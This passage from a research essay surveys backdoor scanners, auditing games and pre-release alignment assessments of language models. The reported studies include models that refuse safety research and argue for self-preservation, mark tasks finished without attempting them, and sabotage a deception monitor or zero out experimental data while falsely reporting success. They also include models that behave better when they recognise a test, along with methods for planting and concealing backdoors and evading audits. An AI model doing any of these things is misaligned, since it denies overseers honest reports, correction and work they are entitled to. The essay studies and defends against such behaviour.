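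A probe reads only the activations that an input produces, so it may not detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that set off the backdoor, which an examiner with a finished model does not have. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker has to supply the trigger, than to certifying it beforehand.

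Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features did suppress it. Deleting a feature that detects the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

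In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a poisoned model with the original from before the tampering. The best feature never fired on a clean prompt and caught a quarter of the triggered ones. That was the most any feature could catch, because the scoring rule counted only the strongest 5% of responses and a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger. But the experiment covered one small model, and an approver who receives a finished model from a supplier may not have an untouched original for comparison.

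### TrojAI

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoored model or for the backdoor itself. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians but has learned to classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. The programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from outside suppliers and cannot inspect the training data.

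The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. The early ones classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and those with trojans had been trained partly on images with an added coloured shape and a false label. The testers tried to make all the models accurate and hard to fool, since a detector might otherwise mistake poor training for a trojan. Competing research teams then submitted detection software, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

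Most of the successful detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison, but in large models the oddities become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a change to the input that reliably forces a particular output. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

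For each group of rounds, the table gives the highest AUC they report for a trigger-inversion method and the size of the test sets.

| Type of model | Best AUC | Models in each test set |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (five rounds) | 0.86 to 0.93 | 100 to 288 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text (two rounds) | 0.94 to 0.95 | 480 to 504 |
| Question-answering models | 0.92 | 360 |
| Object detectors (two rounds) | 0.93 to 0.96 | 144 to 185 |
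| Reinforcement-learning agents (two rounds) | 1.00 | 238 to 296 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 48 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | 12 |

The perfect score for language models seems to conflict with the programme's conclusion that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Part of the explanation is that the test set contained only 12 models. If half of them had trojans and a detector caught all six, it could still miss up to 39% of similar trojans, at 95% confidence. The trojans in the test set were also an easy kind, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed response that appeared more than 95% of the time.

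The testers then tried the four top detectors on language models whose trojans worked less reliably. Each detector had scored 1.00 in the competition, but the scores now varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Detectors had held up much better in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median drop in score was less than 0.05. The weakness matters because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be content with one that works only occasionally.

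BAIT, one of the winning methods for language models, relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response. A model that has learned a planted sentence tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of it once given the first word. BAIT therefore tries every entry in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for one that leads to an almost certain continuation. Its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods they had adapted. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own poisoned models, it detected 92% of those in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third.

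TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. If nearly all the cows in an image classifier's training data are standing on grass, the classifier may use the grass to recognise cows, and someone could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. These "natural" trojans caused persistent false alarms. Some of these alarms are still useful for certification, because a shortcut that reliably makes a model fail is a flaw even if nobody intended it, but an approver can't treat finding one as proof of sabotage.

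Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team or certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. They also call for careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters while the model runs, and continuous monitoring. Detectors tended to overfit to one round of the competition and were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, so a certifier has good reason to use more than one kind of scan.

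### Recovering a hidden trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings to get varied output.
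2. It collects fragments that keep recurring in that output.
3. It tests each fragment for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and that output differs from its usual answer.
4. It adds the ten most suspicious fragments to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

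The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed hostile response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In some of the misses, the trigger was not in the set of recurring fragments. In others, the scanner had the right fragment but did not rank it in the top ten.

An examiner often does not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest models, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that substitute words can also activate a backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more selectively.

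The 88% rate may not hold for other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted response, although they differed in architecture and training method. There were no false alarms in 13 models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, at 95% confidence.

On the task with variable outputs, where the trigger led models to write insecure code, the scanner found five of six backdoored models. This rate is similar to that for the fixed response, but the sample was much smaller. The scanner's final step also used a different measure for each task. For the fixed response, it measured whether the answers to different questions had become alike, and for insecure code, it used a program that looks for security holes. Someone who did not know what misbehaviour to expect would not know which measure to choose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored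 language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other backdoors, and recommends it as one component of a wider defence.

Knowing the misbehaviour in advance does not always make it possible to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

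### When the model does not leak its training data

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether memorised text revealed the backdoor in one of their own models. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples, so a scanner that depends on leaked examples would have had little text to analyse.

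Their alternative starts with a public model that the examiner believes to be clean. The examiner trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The examiner then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for any on which their activations still differ.

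In the main example, the backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test pool contained 518 groups of ten prompts. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but it ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average group. This would have given an auditor who did not know about the backdoor a strong clue to its subject.

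All eight backdoored models reacted far more strongly to their real triggers than to ordinary prompts. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts, which exist only if the trigger has a meaning. If the trigger is a random string of characters, the method is not expected to find it from ordinary text. The experiments covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and some of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers.

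Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. The original backdoor worked every time, but the evasive versions worked only 13% to 48% of the time. They interpret this as evidence that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, which may be right, but a weakened backdoor can still do damage. One version worked 48% of the time, and its revealing group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. This version also activated on 8% of the prompts that should have left it inactive, so ordinary testing might have caught it.

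### Repairing a poisoned model

If a scan finds a backdoor, the developer can discard the model or try to repair it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, an advance on the training in *Sleeper Agents*. This method disturbs a model's activations to bring out a specified bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. In the models tested, it improved the removal of backdoors without using the trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones.

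TrojAI tested repair methods on both poisoned and clean image classifiers. Simple pruning, which deletes parts of the network, left trojans working 24% of the time and cut accuracy on ordinary images to 71% in the poisoned models and 51% in the clean ones. With a method that corrected suspicious activations while the model ran, trojans worked 7% of the time, and accuracy was 96% in poisoned models and 98% in clean ones. But this method had first learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them poisoned, and a collection like that would be very expensive to build for large language models.

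Another TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, trains a classifier on random labels until it forgets its task and the trojan, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean examples. It did well on images and text, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is completely clean. Repair also changes the weights, so an approver would have to evaluate the repaired model as a new checkpoint.

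### What a clean scan entitles an approver to say

A clean scan lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. Let $\pi$ be the probability of such a backdoor before the scan, $m$ the share that the scanner misses, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose an approver thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor like the one in Microsoft's main test. The scanner missed the backdoor in 5 of 41 models, so $m$ is about 0.12. It raised no false alarms, so we can treat $f$ as zero. A clean scan then lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.12%.

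Now suppose the approver sees a separate 1% chance of a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect at all. For that kind, $m$ is 1, so the probability stays at 1%. The total risk falls only from about 2% to 1.1%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the undetectable kind. For networks covered by the undetectability theorem, no efficient scanner could do noticeably better.

An alarm is easier to interpret than a clean result, because an examiner who recovers a trigger can run it and watch what the model does. A clean result offers nothing comparable to check, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that a model has no backdoor.

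An approver could defend saying, "We scanned this checkpoint for fixed trigger phrases that produce fixed responses and found none. In tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner missed about one in eight." The approver could not apply that error rate to a much larger frontier model, or to triggers that depend on the meaning of a conversation. The statement also would not cover anything stored outside the weights, such as an agent's memory, because the scanner does not inspect it.

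Running the same scanner on the frozen weights a year later would probably add little. A better scanner could still find a backdoor the first one missed, so the developer has good reason to keep a copy of the checkpoint and scan it again when methods improve.

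## Experiments in which auditors search for hidden behaviour

A backdoor scanner looks for one kind of flaw, a response to a trigger. An approver also needs to know whether a model has bad habits or aims that it acts on without a trigger. That search is harder to define because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors do this. A red team trains a secret flaw into a model, and a blue team investigates the model for a limited time and reports what it found. The red team then marks the report.

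The meaning of an auditor's win depends on whether some of the models are clean. If some are, the auditor can err by missing a flaw or by accusing a clean model. If the auditor knows that every model has a flaw, the game measures only how often the auditor identifies it, and gives no false-alarm rate.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judgement. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. The red team invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

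The finished model also exploited mistakes that it had only read about. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that, according to the documents, they all earn high scores. The red team therefore concluded that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The team also trained the model never to admit to this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. After exploring freely, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. One simple method was to ask the model to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Another was to force it to begin an answer as if it were writing private notes, after which it sometimes revealed that it was deliberately avoiding any mention of reward models.

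Three teams gave the correct explanation. They succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the mistakes, because they could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The team without access to the training data failed.

It is less clear how much the teams gained from access to the weights. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model mistakes. But Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, without looking inside the model.

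The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from the odd behaviour. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But when the model writes that recipe, features about reward-model mistakes are active. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

One team's failure out of four proves little about training data in general, but a later experiment with the same kind of model gives stronger evidence. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors played without the training data and won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. The new tool translates activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the two train together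 until the descriptions carry enough information to do this. With this tool, the auditors won 12% to 15% of the time, although the descriptions sometimes contain invented details.

Even with the new tool, an outside assessor who receives only the finished model would miss this flaw at least 85% of the time. Access to the training data would probably help a lot, but perhaps less with a flaw that arose naturally, since there may be no small set of documents that explains it.

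### Three saboteurs among five models

The four teams had to find a subtle objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked whether the audit that Anthropic runs before a release would detect an easier target, a model that was openly sabotaging its work.

The researchers trained five models, two benign and three saboteurs, from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. To make a saboteur, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic and gave it real requests from inside the company. They then removed the instruction and the model's private planning from the transcripts and trained the saboteur on what was left. They used examples of blatant damage for one saboteur and mainly subtler examples for the other two. They also trained one of those two on invented documents about why Claude had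 turned against Anthropic.

One saboteur had to repair a crashing program that watched other AI systems for signs of deception. It emptied the lists of warning signs, so the program could no longer detect anything, and reported that the service was fixed. Another refused to release a model without permission, but in its reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it more autonomy for sabotage later.

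The audit began with Petri, a program in which an auditing model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, which tell the auditing model what kind of situation to try. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

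The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Without him, Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur.

In the other two cases, Petri's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of transcripts. In an invented example, a saboteur scores 10 out of 10 for misbehaviour on ten transcripts and 2 on the other 990, for an average of 2.08. A benign model that scores 3 on a hundred transcripts and 2 on the other 900 averages 2.1, so it looks slightly worse.

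The experiment had a similar problem, because the benign models also misbehaved erratically, more than Anthropic's released models did. Bowman worked around this by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. He still needed Petri to find them, since nobody could read 2,100 transcripts in two hours.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an approver who used the released model as the standard in this game would also have suspected the two benign models.

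Five correct answers out of five are encouraging but weak evidence. An auditor who catches three saboteurs out of three could still miss up to 63% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The game was also easy in important ways, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and all three sometimes sabotaged work so crudely that one transcript was enough to expose them. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

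A model that only ever did slightly poor work would be much harder to catch, because each lapse would look like an honest mistake. The auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what it could do if it tried, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game the UK AI Security Institute ran on deliberate underperformance, none of ten detection methods reliably identified the underperforming models. A saboteur could also behave well whenever it recognised an audit, which Treutlein and colleagues did not test for.

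### AuditBench

People are poor subjects for repeated auditing experiments because they can't redo a search once they know the hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI investigator that could start afresh each time, and gave it 56 models to investigate.

The models were built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

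Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. They planted a behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. They taught concealment using prompts that had made the model confess. The weaker method trained the model on answers to those prompts with the confession removed, and the stronger method also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, the models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts before concealment training, and the stronger method brought the rate below 2% both for them and for the models trained on conversations.

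The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations: ordinary chat alone, and chat with each of 12 tools. They ran the investigator 16 times on every model in each configuration. The table gives the success rates for some configurations.

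| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

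The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it was trained to hide its behaviour. One of them, for instance, makes the model write the user's messages. This exposed a habit of praising Anthropic's researchers, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, but with the tool found it in 14 or 15 out of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training.

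A second AI wrote the batches of prompts, and the investigator needed this help. When it had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used the tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues call it a tool-to-agent gap when a tool produces good evidence but does not help the investigator. For example, investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve. The summaries did help the investigator identify one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But when the model withheld information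 to protect animals, the investigator succeeded in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them.

The way the red team trained a model mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger one. On the latter group, which was the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, but about 85% on models trained on documents, which implies about 31% on those trained on demonstrations. It suited the document-trained models unusually well because it has a model continue raw text, which is close to what they were trained to do.

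Even these rates overstate how useful the investigator would be for certification, because an approver given ten guesses would still have to work out which of them, if any, was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

### Later results

Newer tools have raised some of these scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version of the worst tool in the table, which pushes activations towards honesty. The new version changes the activations only when they look dishonest. It found 80% to 90% of the hidden behaviours, compared with about 40% for the original method on the same models, but the researchers tested it only on the models trained on documents, which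 are the easier half.

Shenoy and colleagues developed an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one adapter to make every copy report its own. An investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench, about the same as with the best tool in the table. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their behaviour correctly at least some of the time. The adapter also made a copy of the model that exploits reward-model mistakes describe 16 of its 52 behaviours, but never the objective behind them.

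The adapter also has a high false-alarm rate. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models with no planted behaviour, the models tended to report behaviours that came from the adapter's own training. An approver would have to check each report by testing whether the model behaves that way.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better. Auditors also struggled with a related task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), where they looked for sabotage in the record of a whole research project without knowing whether the researcher had committed any.

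Audit results remain unstable even with stronger auditing models. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and varied the background material given to the auditors. Among other behaviours, they measured cheating on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. For one pair of auditor and target, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier work on a related test. A short description of that test alone produced most of the increase. For another pair, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to imitate.

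The target models' weights did not change between these audits, so a frozen model can look honest or dishonest depending on what its auditor has read. A certificate based on an automated audit should therefore record the auditor's model, instructions and materials.

### How far a clean audit should reassure

The formula for a clean backdoor scan also works for an audit. As an illustration, suppose an approver thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. The audit finds 58% of flaws, like the best tool on AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

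$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.42}{0.05 \times 0.42 + 0.95} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2%. The audit removes a little over half of the risk. This is not an estimate for any real model, because the 5% is invented and the behaviours in AuditBench are not a random sample of natural flaws.

The assumption of no false alarms has little effect on the estimated chance of a flaw after a clean result. If the audit wrongly flagged one in five models that had no flaw, that chance would be 2.7%. The assumption matters much more when the audit reports a flaw, since at that false-alarm rate only about 13% of the flagged models would have one. The approver would need a second stage of investigation, such as Bowman's reading of the worst transcripts, to avoid rejecting many good models.

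Repeating the audit lowers the risk only if the second run can find flaws that the first missed. Two independent audits with the same detection rate would reduce the risk to about 0.9%, but a second audit would add nothing if the audit always finds the same 58% of flaws and never finds the others. The AuditBench results fall between these extremes. With chat alone, the investigator found the animal-welfare behaviour almost every time and the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in about a quarter of runs. An approver would therefore do better to follow one audit with a different kind than to run the same one twice.

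### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

All these figures come from flaws planted by researchers, and real flaws may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too easy to audit, because brief training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of the network. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. But planted flaws could also be too hard to find, since the red team trains the model to resist questions that auditors are likely to ask. A model that accidentally learned to flatter users would usually have had no such training.

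Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily tools find it. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, and planted each quirk in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found that quirk would then come mostly from the planting method.

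One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the audited model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. It averaged 16.3% when a fresh model had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Mixing unrelated data into the training, which should make it more realistic, had no consistent effect.

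Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters and tested tools that read a model's internals, not complete audits. But their results give some reason to think that the usual planting methods make flaws too easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds a possible explanation for why this could happen in audits that rely on conversation. Its auditor succeeded much more often with models that readily talked about their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A model with a natural flaw may be unable to describe it, because it was never trained on a description of itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour helps with natural behaviour.

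The best argument for planting flaws is that, as with backdoors, researchers have no other way to count what auditors miss. Planted flaws can also give useful results even if they are not typical of natural ones. If Petri's averages can obscure a saboteur that makes no effort to hide, they can also obscure a natural flaw that appears just as rarely. Researchers can also compare two tools on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend planting many kinds of flaw because nobody knows which kind the flaws in future models will resemble.

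I find this reply convincing as a defence of auditing games, but it does not justify applying one detection rate to a real model.

At a detection rate of 22%, the average for the hardest group in AuditBench, a clean audit would lower the approver's 5% estimate only to 3.9%. At 87%, the rate the best tool reached on the easiest group, it would lower the estimate to 0.7%. A natural flaw could be harder to find than any in the benchmark, and then even 3.9% would be too low.

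## Assessments of real models before release

No red team can reveal the true flaws of an ordinarily trained model after the assessment. An assessor can only report how the model behaved in certain situations and give reasons to expect it to behave the same way in use.

### Looking for sabotage of safety research

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a detailed assessment, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were already public. The fourth model, Opus 4.5 Preview, was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

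The institute used Petri, the auditing program from the saboteur experiment, and Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users and generated the results of each tool. In its basic form, Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's servers, and built a close imitation of Claude Code. In the simulation, the tested model worked inside Anthropic.

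The scenarios varied in four ways. The research might aim to weaken a model's tendency to preserve itself or to improve its mathematics. The task might be to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitor. The research might concern the model under test or a different one, and the model might work alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the model chances to do poor work on purpose.

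Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A language model that graded the transcripts flagged a small share of them, but people who read some of those judged them all false alarms. Usually the tested model had made a questionable choice for a reasonable purpose. A harder problem is that the grader could have missed subtle sabotage in the other transcripts, which reading the flagged ones would not reveal. The researchers had no real sabotage to tune the grader on, so nobody knows what share it would catch.

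The tests did show that Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes arguing that self-preservation was legitimate in certain circumstances or that a model should not take part in its own training. When working alone, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it. The refusals depended mainly on the aim of the research, and it made no overall difference whether the model itself was the subject.

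The institute's staff saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the scenario descriptions for the report, objecting to research that involved deception. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the behaviour seen in the simulation also occurs in real use.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident of escaping detection, or in response to a trigger they did not test. They also used a limited set of scenarios and did not examine other ways a misaligned model could do harm.

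Another simulation shows how much the choice of scenario matters. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of an experiment that the models had already objected to. The project leader had overruled the objection and scheduled the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation. In one of them, it replaced the data for the experimental treatment with zeros, so the treatment did nothing, and then reported that the experiment had gone normally.

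Ten other models showed no secret sabotage in 200 runs. One of them, the released Claude Opus 4.5, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of its 20 runs, but told the team. Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario while testing Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The absence of secret sabotage is also weak evidence about any single model, because 20 runs without it are compatible with a rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

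### Whether the models recognised the test

Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways. They first counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but it writes little when it uses tools, and the institute could not read its full reasoning.

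The models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so a mention does not prove that a model believed it was being tested. The absence of a mention proves even less about what a model believed, so the institute also asked the Claude models directly. It showed them pairs of transcripts, one from its own staff's use of Claude Code and one from a simulation, and asked which was the test.

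When the simulation of Claude Code used ordinary coding tasks, the models did little better than chance at telling it from real use. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time. But the models could readily identify the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high.

Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion may be harmless, because the model would also be suspicious if the same tasks came up in real use, so the test would still be representative. That seems right for a model that is rarely given such work. The argument is less convincing when a company uses a model for sensitive research every day, because months of project history and contact with real colleagues could remove the suspicion.

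### Awareness that a model does not mention

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model considered that it might be in a test without saying so. Its output mentioned testing about 30% more often than that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and different wording, so the number of mentions can change without much change in the model's thinking.

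The latest figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. As cheema describes the method, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview is not comparable because it counted transcripts where the model merely considered that the situation might be a test.

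cheema's main complaint is that the card does not estimate how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that recognises a test might behave better to make a good impression. It might also behave worse because it thinks that nothing real is at stake.

Models have sometimes misbehaved even when they suspected a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an assessment of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave. It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 in which it did not. There were too few runs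 to show whether sabotage was more or less likely when the model mentioned a test.

To measure how recognising a test affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representation of being in a test. According to *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, the model became slightly more willing to cooperate with misuse and slightly more deceptive. The unmodified tests had therefore made it look a little safer than it was. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 likewise describes the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest", although the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use.

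Another way is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single artificial task.

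If an effect of that size were general, it would matter a great deal for certification. Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $r_1$ its failure rate when it recognises them and $r_0$ its rate when it does not. The tests will then show a failure rate of

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests as tests, and use peralice's two rates for $r_1$ and $r_0$. The tests would show a failure rate of about 22%, but the model would fail 34% of the time in real work if it treated all of that work as real. If it recognised every test, the measured failure rate would be only 7%. More tests of the same kind would not correct the underestimate.

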